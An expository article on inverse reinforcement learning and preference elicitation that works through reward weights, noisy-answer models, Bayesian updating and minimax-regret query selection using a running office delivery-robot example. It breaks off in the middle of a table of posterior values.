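# Inverse reinforcement learning from preference queries over policies

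## Rewards, policies and what a comparison reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from a task, expressed as a reward function. This function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, and the person wants the sum of those numbers over time to be high. Ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, searches for behaviour that earns a high total under a given reward function, whereas the inverse methods infer the reward function from evidence about good behaviour. That evidence usually consists of demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task, but the expert can also compare two ways of doing the task and say which is better. The learning algorithm can combine many such answers into an estimate of the reward function, often with Bayesian statistics.

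### Policies and their value

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of acting step by step under uncertainty. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor and a reward function. "Markov" means the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

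For a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, the state might include its position and whether the lift has arrived, and the actions are the moves it can make. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run of a policy. Since both the policy and the building involve chance, the same policy produces different trajectories from run to run.

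The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts at γᵗ of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. The value of a policy π is its expected discounted total:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Adding up rewards in this way is an assumption about what people want. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) make this assumption in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, but they also give an alternative, in which an agent collects gold coins in a maze with traps. Its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out and zero if it does not.

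A second assumption does even more work. Suppose the reward in each state is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the feature scores of the state and w lists the weights. The weights are the same at every step and in every run, so they come out of the sum and out of the expectation:

V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w · μ(π)

Here μ(π) is the vector of expected feature totals, which Abbeel and Ng call feature expectations. These totals depend only on the policy and the environment, so a learner with a good simulator can estimate them without asking anyone. The weights w contain all the information about what the expert wants. Two policies with equal totals have equal values for any w, so no question about that pair can teach the learner anything about the weights. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell,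 Knox and Brunskill, 2026) also describes single trajectories by their summed features, and μ(π) is the average of those sums over the runs of a policy.

Suppose the office manager now judges the robot on speed and quiet. Policy A takes the short way past the desks and has expected totals of 8 for speed and 2 for quiet, written (8, 2). Policy B uses the service corridor and has expected totals of (3, 6). The manager's weights, which the learner cannot see, are 0.4 for speed and 0.6 for quiet. A is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, and B is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.8, so the manager should prefer B by a fairly small margin.

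Those totals are averages. On an afternoon when the floor is half empty, a single run of A might score (6, 5), which is worth 5.4 and beats the average run of B. So it matters whether the learner asks about policies or runs. A policy query asks the expert to choose the best of two or more whole policies, while a trajectory query asks for the best of two or more individual runs or short clips. The algebra is nearly the same for both, but a manager who watches one run of each policy may honestly prefer the worse policy.

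### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave the inverse problem its standard form, which is to extract the reward function from optimal behaviour in a known Markov decision process. They also identified its main difficulty, that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and called it degeneracy.

The set of rewards that make the expert's policy optimal can be described exactly. A policy is optimal if, in every state, taking one different action and then returning to the policy would not earn more. For a known policy and environment, each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the rewards. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them with equality, because every policy then earns the same. More data of the same kind therefore cannot rule out this useless alternative to the expert's true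 reward.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard part of the ambiguity as superficial. A constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no decision in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states, for example, create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The more serious ambiguity is that two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere can agree on what is optimal in the one environment where the learner watched the expert. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

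A robot that only has to do the task as well as the expert, in the same building, does not need to know which reward weights are right. Abbeel and Ng show that if a learner finds a policy whose feature totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, that policy's value lies within ε of the expert's value for every weight vector of length at most one. In another building, with different corridors and trade-offs, the expert's feature totals may be out of reach, and the robot then needs the weights.

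Suppose the delivery robot's building also has a carpeted lift lobby, and a policy C that uses it scores (9, 7), beating both A and B on speed and on quiet. Any manager who puts some positive weight on each will demonstrate C, so the learner will find out nothing about how this manager trades one against the other. Asking the manager to compare A and B does give information about the trade-off, even though the manager would never demonstrate either. Comparisons also leave some things about the manager's preferences hidden, and later work on questions about whole policies describes these limits in detail.

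### Judging without demonstrating

An expert's demonstration usually carries far more information than one answer to a preference query. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out in *APReL* that a choice between two trajectories yields at most one bit. A faultless demonstration, by contrast, implies that the behaviour shown is at least as good as every alternative. The case for preference queries is therefore strongest where demonstrations are unavailable or bad.

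Doing a task, stating its reward and judging how well it was done are separate abilities. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but do not believe they could write down the weights for "driving well", which would have to balance following distance, speed, lane changes and much else. This is a reason to learn from demonstrations. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, consider an expert who can neither write the reward nor demonstrate the behaviour, but can still watch two attempts and rank them. Their motivating case is a swarm of robots. The goal concerns what the swarm does as a group, so nobody knows what reward to give each robot, and a person can hardly act out the whole swarm. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of robots with many joints and bodies quite unlike a human one. Sadigh,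 Dragan and colleagues, in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, add aggressive driving manoeuvres, and observe that people also struggle to say how much numerical reward an action deserves.

Recent work on teaching robots supports the general point but also shows how much depends on the equipment. According to *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), guiding an arm by hand requires safe access to the robot, a control mode in which the arm yields to pressure, and a user who can move it comfortably. In a user study for *TeleDex* (2026), which tests a phone as a remote control for robots, people who demonstrated by keyboard had trouble controlling rotations. Swarms are also now a weaker example of a task that people cannot demonstrate. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), human operators demonstrated missions using ready-made behaviours such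 as "stop" and "random walk", and did about as well as policies trained by reinforcement learning. In a mission that required standing still, they reached a perfect score by ordering every robot to stop. So when people cannot demonstrate a task, the reason is often the controls they have, and a better interface can make demonstration possible.

### An answer as a cut through the weights

Back to the manager, who compares A with B and answers "B". If the answer contains no error, then

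w · μ(B) > w · μ(A), or equivalently w · (−5, 4) > 0,

because (−5, 4) is what remains when A's totals are subtracted from B's. Let the two weights sum to one and write the speed weight as w₁, so that the quiet weight is 1 − w₁. The inequality becomes 4(1 − w₁) > 5w₁, which gives w₁ < 4/9, or about 0.44. Before the question the speed weight could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One answer has removed more than half of that range, and the true value of 0.4 is still inside what remains.

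Another comparison can give a lower bound on w₁. Let policy D have totals (6, 3) and policy E have (2, 5). Under the hidden weights, D is worth 4.2 and E is worth 3.8, so the manager picks D, and the same algebra gives w₁ > 1/3. Together, the two answers place the speed weight between 0.33 and 0.44. Asking the manager to compare C and A would not narrow this range, because C is better under every pair of positive weights.

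The same geometry applies with more features. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes each answer as a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the origin of the space of weights, perpendicular to the difference in feature totals. The answer rules out the weights on one side. The boundary passes through the origin because doubling every weight does not change the inequality, so only the direction of the weight vector matters and a learner may fix its length by convention. After several answers, the remaining weights form an intersection of half-spaces, a convex region that further answers can only shrink.

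How fast the surviving region shrinks depends on the questions. The best question splits it into equal halves. Shi and Knox borrow a method from convex optimisation that needs on the order of n log κ questions for n features, where κ is n times the size of the starting region divided by the tolerated error. Ten times the precision therefore requires only a fixed number of extra questions per feature. The bound depends on being able to make the desired cut, so Shi and Knox invent hypothetical trajectories with whatever feature totals produce it. A learner restricted to real policies can make only the cuts that those policies' feature totals allow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ask about imagined trajectories, and accept that many of them may be physically impossible.

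### Allowing for wrong answers

The cut also makes no allowance for wrong answers. If the manager is distracted and says "A" by mistake, the learner concludes that the speed weight exceeds 4/9 and permanently rules out the true weights. A later, correct answer may contradict the first one, and then no weights fit all the answers.

People answer preference queries inconsistently. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) notes that users may attend to features the robot does not have, may not follow a linear reward, or may be unsure. Two options may also be too close for a person to tell apart, or the person may want different things at different moments. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) illustrates changing wants with someone who likes one room temperature for exercise and another for relaxing. A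 response model accounts for inconsistent answers by giving the probability of each answer, given the reward function and the options shown.

One such model comes from adding noise to the error-free rule. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, suppose that the person perceives the value of each option with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and picks whichever looks better. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2σ, so

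P("B") = Φ( (V(B) − V(A)) / √2σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. This is the probit model. It goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) records, also bears the name Thurstone-Mosteller law of comparative judgement.

The more common choice today is the logistic or Bradley-Terry model:

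P("B") = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(B) − V(A))))

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows the model approaches the error-free rule. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. The 2011 work uses an exponential formula of the same family to model how experts choose actions while demonstrating. Only the product of β and the weights enters the formula, so a manager with large weights and a low β can be indistinguishable from one with small weights and a high β. The learner therefore has to fix either β or the scale of the weights.

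For the robot, the values differ by 0.4, and the logistic model with β = 1 gives a probability of 0.60 that the manager says "B". A probit model with σ of about 1.13 also gives 0.60. The two models' predictions differ widely when one option is much better than the other. If the values differ by 8, the logistic model predicts one wrong answer in about 3,000 and the probit model one in about 3.5 million. Both error rates are too low to be believable for a tired person. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the question, which keeps the predicted error rate from falling below 5%.

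A response model lets the learner use Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, a probability for each candidate weight vector before any answers, multiplies each by the probability of the answer actually received, and rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the posterior:

P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

Suppose the learner considers only four speed weights, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each with prior probability 1/4. For a speed weight w₁, B is worth 4 − 9w₁ more than A. With β = 1, the probability of the answer "B" under the four weights is 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.04, respectively. Multiplying these by 1/4 gives 0.225, 0.150, 0.049 and 0.010, which add up to 0.434. Dividing each product by that sum gives the posterior, which becomes the prior for the question about D and E.

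| Speed weight | Value of B minus value of A | Probability of "B" | Posterior after "B" | Posterior after "B", then "D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | −3.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Treating the answers as error-free would have ruled out 0.6 and 0.8 after the first one. Here they only become less likely, and they can recover if later answers favour them, as 0.6 does after the second. The true weight, 0.4, becomes the most likely only after the second answer, and by a small margin, because two noisy answers are weak evidence.

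The posterior's accuracy depends on the response model. With Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, the speed weight of 0.8 would have a probability of 0.05 after the first answer instead of 0.02. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the Bradley-Terry assumption limiting but use it for part of their work. They switch to the error-free rule when a language model answers in place of a person. Updating every combination of weights also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Ten candidate values for each of six features would make a million combinations, so software such as the APReL library of Bıyık and colleagues represents the posterior by random samples.

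## Choosing questions to limit the worst loss, 2000 to 2010

Some questions are far more useful than others, as the office manager's comparisons of routes showed. Decision analysts worked on choosing good questions before anyone applied the idea to reward functions. To advise someone on a matter such as medical treatment, they need the person's utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Measuring the whole function can take hours of interviewing, but the advice may depend on only a small part of it.

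### Asking only what the decision needs

The classical interview uses the standard gamble. The analyst gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The person then chooses between an intermediate outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the person is indifferent at p = 0.7, the intermediate outcome has a utility of 0.7. Finding this value of p takes several questions, and the analyst has to repeat them for every intermediate outcome.

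Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, gave up on measuring everything. They treat the person's utilities as random variables, estimate a prior from the utilities of earlier patients, and choose each question by its value of information:

value of information = P(yes) × EU(best decision after "yes") + P(no) × EU(best decision after "no") − EU(best decision now)

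EU is expected utility, averaged over the system's remaining uncertainty about the person. If the same decision is best after either answer, the question has no value, however much it reveals. The system stops asking questions when the expected loss from following its current recommendation falls below a chosen threshold.

Their test case was prenatal diagnosis. A woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, both of which raise the risk of miscarriage, or no test. Clinicians recommended testing to all women over 35, although in the model the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. The model had 108 outcomes. Chajewska and colleagues had the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women, and used some to estimate the prior and the others to simulate answers. The interview took 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average,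 depending on the mother's age, and the resulting advice lost 0.01 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. A stricter threshold raised the average to 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the loss to 0.015 or less. The questions were probably also easy to answer, because people are least reliable near their point of indifference and the first question was on average 0.41 away from it. But 51 records were too few to learn reliably how a woman's utility for one outcome varies with her utility for another, so the researchers treated the utilities as independent for these results.

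A question that has no value alone can also be valuable as the first in a series. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with seven outcomes. The first six can be arranged in a ring. The user loves two neighbouring ones (utility about 0.95 each) and dislikes the other four (about 0.05 each), but the system does not know which pair the user loves. Each of six risky decisions gives an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes, and a safe decision guarantees the seventh outcome, which has a utility of about 0.75.

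Suppose the system asks about outcome 1 and the user says they love it. The pair is then either 1 and 2 or 6 and 1. The risky decision that leads to 1 or 2 is worth 0.95 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The average is 0.725, so the safe decision, worth 0.75, is still better. No single question about an outcome changes the recommendation, so a system that looks only one question ahead asks nothing. But three well-chosen questions are always enough to identify the pair and raise the user's utility from 0.75 to 0.95.

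Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner cannot see the state directly. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. The actions are questions, each with a penalty for asking it, and final decisions, which end the interview. Answers are noisy observations of the state. The value of each question in the optimal plan depends on the questions that could follow it. The plan is hard to compute because utilities and lottery probabilities vary continuously, and Boutilier had to approximate it. A problem with only four outcomes took over three hours of preparation, and the system frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

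### Regret over a set of possible rewards

A prior may not exist for a new task or a new kind of user. Two papers on one-off decisions considered the worst case instead of using a prior: *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier) and *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006). *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) later extended this approach to reward functions.

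Methods that limit the worst loss start from a set 𝓡 of reward functions that the user might have. Linear inequalities define this set, so it is a polytope (a region with flat sides). The inequalities can come from an expert's initial bounds, from answers to questions, or from observed behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, the learner knows a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each action in each state, and the polytope is a box with one dimension per state-action pair.

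They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies. The number f(s, a) is the discounted total, over all time steps, of the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a. With a discount factor of 0.95 these numbers add up to 20. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding up gives the policy value, r · f. This is the formula w · μ(π) again, with every state-action pair as a separate feature. The frequencies also determine the policy, since f(s, a) divided by the total for state s is the probability of choosing a there. Minimax regret then takes three steps:

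R(f, r) = max over g of (r · g) − r · f

MR(f) = max over r in 𝓡 of R(f, r)

MMR = min over f of MR(f)

The first line is the regret of policy f under reward function r, which is how much less value f achieves than the best policy g for r. The second is the regret of f under the worst-case reward function. The third is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve.

Suppose the delivery robot can use only route A, with expected totals of 8 for speed and 2 for quiet, or route B, with 3 and 6. The manager has said only that a unit of speed and a unit of quiet are each worth between 0 and 1. The worst case for route A is that speed is worth 0 and quiet 1, because B then scores 6 and A scores 2, a regret of 4. The worst case for route B is that speed is worth 1 and quiet 0, which gives a regret of 8 − 3 = 5. A robot that has to commit to one route should therefore take A. Regan and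 Boutilier also allow policies that randomise, and a robot that took A with probability 5/9 and B otherwise would have a worst-case expected regret of about 2.2.

Most earlier work on decision processes with uncertain parameters used the maximin criterion, which picks the policy with the highest value in its own worst case. Here the worst case for both routes is that speed and quiet are worth nothing. Both routes then earn zero, so maximin ranks them equally. Minimax regret penalises a policy only where a better one was available, so this case does not count against either route.

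### Computing the policy

To find the minimax-regret policy, Regan and Boutilier look for the policy f and the smallest number δ such that r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every policy g and every reward function r in the set. There are infinitely many of these inequalities, so they generate constraints as needed. They cannot work backwards through time, as a planner can for an ordinary decision process, because treating each step separately would let the adversary change the reward function from one step to the next.

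A master problem finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret against a short list of adversary choices, each a reward function paired with its best policy. A subproblem then searches the full set for the choice that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret exceeds the maximum found in the master problem, the algorithm adds the choice to the list and solves both problems again. Once the two values are equal, the policy minimizes maximum regret over the full set.

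For the two fixed routes, suppose the list starts with the case where only speed counts. The master problem returns route A with a regret of 0. The subproblem returns the case where only quiet counts, in which A has a regret of 4, and this case is added to the list. The master problem now compares a regret of 4 for A with 5 for B and returns A again. The subproblem also returns 4, so the calculation ends.

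The master problem is an ordinary linear program that can be solved quickly. The subproblem needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, so solving it exactly is practical only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values makes it much faster, and the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), Regan and Boutilier cite a proof by Xu and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. They save time by listing in advance the policies that are optimal for at least one possible reward function, since the adversary never needs any other.

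The length of this list depends mainly on the number of unknown reward parameters. In decision processes with 64 states, the list averaged about 10 policies for four parameters and about 6,100 for eight, and compiling the longer list took around 22 hours. A partial list is often good enough. With 256 states and six parameters, 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%, and each calculation took less than half a second, which is fast enough to run between questions.

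### Bound queries

The 2009 paper uses a simple question called a bound query, which asks "Is r(s, a) at least b?" The answer tightens either the lower or the upper bound on that reward. A person can answer without thinking in numbers, because the query is equivalent to a standard gamble. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, "Is this worth at least 0.5?" becomes a choice between having this for certain and tossing a coin for the best or the worst outcome.

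The learner has to decide which reward to ask about. One rule, halving the largest gap, picks the reward with the widest interval between its bounds. The current-solution rule first multiplies each gap by the visitation frequency of that state-action pair under the minimax-regret policy or the adversary's policy, whichever is larger, and then picks the reward with the largest product. The reasoning is that a reward neither policy collects does not affect the regret. Both rules set b at the midpoint of the chosen reward's interval.

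Suppose the robot's building has a loading dock that neither route passes, and entering it could be worth anything from −10 to 10. A learner that halves the largest gap asks about the dock and gains nothing. Under the current-solution rule, the dock has a weight of zero, speed has 8 × 1 = 8 and quiet has 6 × 1 = 6, so the learner asks whether a unit of speed is worth at least 0.5. A yes would reduce route A's worst-case regret from 4 to 1.5. The manager's hidden speed weight is 0.4, so the answer is no, and the robot switches to route B, which now has the lower worst-case regret, 2.5. B is in fact the right route, but the learner can only guarantee at this point that the loss is at most 2.5.

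Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, so each problem had 50 unknown rewards. They paired each rule with both minimax-regret and maximin policies. A simulated expert, a program that looks up the true reward and never errs, answered the queries. With minimax-regret policies and the current-solution rule, the worst-case regret reached zero after fewer than 100 queries on average, which proves that the policy is optimal. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 queries.

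Under the current-solution rule, most of the uncertainty about the reward function remained at the end, when the intervals between the bounds still had 67.8% of their original total length. Halving the largest gap instead reduced this to 15.6% but produced a worse policy. The current-solution rule led to no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few important ones. It even produced better worst-case values than the maximin policies did, except at the very start.

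The second test was to divide computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 900 state-action pairs, and regret was close to zero after about 200 queries. The learner had queried only 12% of the pairs, while the same rule with maximin policies queried 68%. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), Regan and Boutilier simulated a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. A carer's preferences would determine 12 reward parameters, such as the cost of an intrusive prompt. The learner updated its list of candidate policies while it waited for answers, and found the optimal policy after about 60 bound queries. With a fixed list, regret stopped falling after about 40 queries, at 18% of its initial level. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011), they also exploited the additive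 structure of many reward functions.

All these results depend on someone being able to judge the reward for one action in one state. Regan and Boutilier point out that people may confuse immediate reward with long-term value. For example, a lift lobby can seem good only because of where the lift goes. Bound queries do not prevent this confusion. Comparing whole policies would prevent it, because the expert judges the total reward. The 2009 paper names such comparisons as a possible query but does not test them, and it warns that they are mentally demanding. It also suggests showing people the expected number of rewarding events under each policy, which amounts to comparing feature totals such as (8, 2) and (3, 6). Policy comparisons were still listed as future work in 2011.

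### The best shortlist is also a best question

A shop that shows a customer several products is recommending them, but it also learns from which one the customer picks. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, studied how these two purposes conflict and found that, for one question at a time, they need not. Their short summary, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), defines a measure for each purpose. The expected utility of selection is the value of a set S as a shortlist, from which the user takes the option they pick:

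EUS(S) = Σ P(user picks x) × EU(x, given that the user picked x)

The sum runs over the options x in S. The expected posterior utility is the value of S as a question, after which the system may recommend anything, including options outside S:

EPU(S) = Σ P(user picks x) × EU(best option overall, given that the user picked x)

Subtracting the expected utility of the best recommendation now from EPU gives the value of information, as in the work of Chajewska and colleagues.

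The robot has four possible routes, A (8, 2), B (3, 6), D (6, 3) and E (2, 5). As in the earlier Bayesian example, the speed weight is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and the two weights sum to one. On average, A is worth 5.0, B and D are worth 4.5 each, and E is worth 3.5. If the manager always picks the better route in a pair, some of the possible pairs score as follows.

| Pair shown | Value as a shortlist (EUS) | Value as a question (EPU) |
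|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| B and D | 5.10 | 5.65 |
| A and D | 5.10 | 5.55 |
| D and E | 4.70 | 5.55 |

Given A and B, the manager picks B if the speed weight is 0.2 or 0.4 and A otherwise, and each pick is the best of all four routes. A shortlist of D and E is worse than recommending A alone, but asking the manager to choose between them is a fairly good question, because the system can use the answer to decide whether to recommend A or B. B and D have the same average value, but B is a much better route to pair with A because it does well exactly where A does badly. A shortlist of the options with the highest individual averages is therefore usually poor.

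No pair scores higher than A and B in either column. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that when answers contain no errors, a shortlist with the highest EUS also has the highest EPU among sets of its size. Their proof takes any question S and replaces each option with whatever the system would recommend if the user picked that option. For example, A and D become A and B. A user who chooses freely from the new set does at least as well as one who accepts the system's recommendation after answering S, so the new set's EUS is at least the EPU of S. The best shortlist's EUS is at least as high as the new set's, and its EPU is never below its EUS, so it is at least as good a question as S. A set with the highest EPU may not have the highest EUS, as B and D show.

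The result saves a lot of computing time. For a catalogue of 506 products, finding the best question directly took two weeks, and finding the best shortlist took two days. Building the shortlist greedily, one product at a time, took 0.93 seconds. Greedy search has a performance guarantee here because EUS is submodular, meaning that an extra option adds less to a longer list. Repeating the replacement step from the proof until nothing changes took 0.05 seconds, but this method can stop at a set that is not the best. If answers follow the logistic response model, the best shortlist can be only slightly worse than the best question.

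Asking the user to choose between whole decisions can also be worthwhile when questions about single outcomes are not. In Boutilier's seven-outcome problem, the system could ask whether the user prefers the safe decision or the risky one that leads to outcomes 1 or 2. One time in six the user would take the risky one and gain 0.2, so this question is worth about 0.03 even to a system that looks only one step ahead. More generally, *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* proves that when only one question remains, no question with k possible answers beats asking for the best of k suitably chosen decisions. Later policy queries build on the same criterion, expected utility of selection (EUS). For example, the APRIL algorithm of Akrour and colleagues approximates EUS to choose which robot behaviour to show next.

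### Worst case or average

The two criteria can lead to different choices from the same information. Among the four routes above, A has the highest average, 5.0, but it scores 2.2 less than B if the speed weight is 0.2. D is never more than 1.8 below the best route, so it is the minimax regret choice if the robot must commit to one route, even though it is not the best route for any of the four weights. D's average is 0.5 lower than A's. Accepting that reduction is sensible if a bad outcome would be a disaster or if the probabilities are guesswork, but otherwise it is rather a lot to give up.

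Viappiani and Boutilier compare Bayesian and regret-based methods in a later, longer paper, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), but don't choose between them. Bayesian methods can use what is known about other people and allow for wrong answers, but they need a prior and can be slow. Regret-based methods need only bounds and give a guarantee, but Viappiani and Boutilier say their main limitation is that they can't deal naturally with noisy answers.

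That limitation is serious when a person answers the questions. Suppose a unit of speed is actually worth 0.1 to the manager and a unit of quiet 1, but the manager mistakenly says that speed is worth at least 0.5. The learner then recommends route A and guarantees a loss of at most 1.5, but the true loss is 3.5. Later answers cannot undo the mistake in any method that treats answers as error-free. Regret suits the server problem better because each server's answers come from its own optimisation and simulation, which are slow to run but not subject to fatigue or distraction.

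## Inverse reinforcement learning restated as preference elicitation, 2011

Like the regret-based methods, inverse reinforcement learning could not recover from mistakes while it assumed that experts always act optimally, because one mistake in a demonstration could rule out the expert's true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir published the first Bayesian version in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), where an action that is poor under a reward function only makes that function less likely. They mentioned preference elicitation as one possible use. In 2011 Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis derived inverse reinforcement learning from preference elicitation, although their method still learns from demonstrations, without queries.

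### The likelihood of 2007

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, is not exploring, and follows a policy that stays the same over time. They score each observed action by its optimal Q-value, Q\*(s, a), which is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Under a reward function R, the likelihood of seeing the expert take actions a₁ to a_T in states s₁ to s_T is proportional to

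exp( α [Q\*(s₁, a₁) + … + Q\*(s_T, a_T)] )

where α expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Multiplying this by a prior on R gives the posterior.

The prior can encode knowledge about the task. A uniform prior is suitable when only the range of the rewards is known. A Gaussian prior suits tasks in which most states have negligible rewards, and a beta distribution with peaks at both ends suits tasks with a few valuable goals. For simulated adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, since a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure. This prior produced more accurate reward estimates than a uniform or Gaussian prior.

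They also proved that the learner can plan with the posterior mean reward function. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward function. The best policy for the mean reward function therefore has the lowest expected loss.

Choi and Kim point out in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that this policy can still contradict a flawless expert. Their example is a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, where the best policy always heads right. The learner sees the optimal action in every state. Yet the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function stays at the left end once there, because the mean includes many reward functions that fit the behaviour badly. Choi and Kim prefer the single most probable reward function, which led to smaller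 losses than the mean in all four comparisons in gridworlds with a Gaussian prior. The theorem still holds because it concerns the average over the posterior, not any particular case. But a single best guess gives no measure of uncertainty, which a learner needs to choose good questions.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the exponential formula an ad hoc choice and probably the weakest point of the 2007 approach, because it connects actions directly to rewards and leaves out the policy that produced the actions.

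If the formula is taken literally, adding a constant to every reward also changes the likelihood, even though it changes no decision. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the learner adds 0.1 to every reward, every Q-value rises by 1, and with α = 1 the likelihood of ten observed actions grows by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Dividing each action's exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions removes this effect. Ramachandran and Amir include a normalising constant, but they treat it as equal for all reward functions when they sample. Choi and Kim wrote the 2007 likelihood with the full division, and later papers usually give it in that form.

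### A prior on rewards and a prior on policies

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put the policy back with two priors. The first, ξ(R), covers the reward functions a person might have. The second, ψ(π | R), covers the policies that someone with reward function R might follow, so it describes how well people pursue what they want. The probability of a demonstration D under a policy π is a product over time steps:

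P(D | π) = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) × τ(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here τ is the probability that the environment moves to the next state, or, at the first step, that it starts there. These factors are the same for every reward function and every policy, so they cancel when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior to sum to one:

P(R | D) ∝ ξ(R) × ∫ [Π π(aₜ | sₜ)] ψ(π | R) dπ

The integral averages the probability of the demonstrated actions over all the policies that a person with reward function R might follow. If the lift is slow during a demonstration, the manager's response is evidence about the manager's preferences, but the delay itself is not. The transition probabilities still matter indirectly, because the learner needs them to work out which actions are good.

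To make ψ concrete, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assume a softmax policy:

π(a | s) = exp(η Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(η Q\*(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in state s. The inverse temperature η sets how reliably the demonstrator takes the best action, as β does for answers in the logistic model. Each pair of R and η determines exactly one policy, so a prior on η completes the model. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis chose a gamma distribution and set both parameters to 1 in their experiments, which gives density exp(−η) and mean 1. The framework also allows other assumptions, such as a prior on how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimum.

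### A small posterior

Suppose the office manager steers the delivery robot by remote control on three trips. Each trip starts with a choice between route A, with totals of 8 for speed and 2 for quiet, and route B, with 3 and 6. The manager takes B, B and then A. The learner considers two reward functions, with speed weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and two inverse temperatures, 0.5 and 2. It gives each of the four combinations a prior probability of 1/4. B is worth 0.4 more than A under the first weight and 1.4 less under the second.

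| Speed weight | Inverse temperature | Probability of taking B | Likelihood of B, B, A | Posterior |
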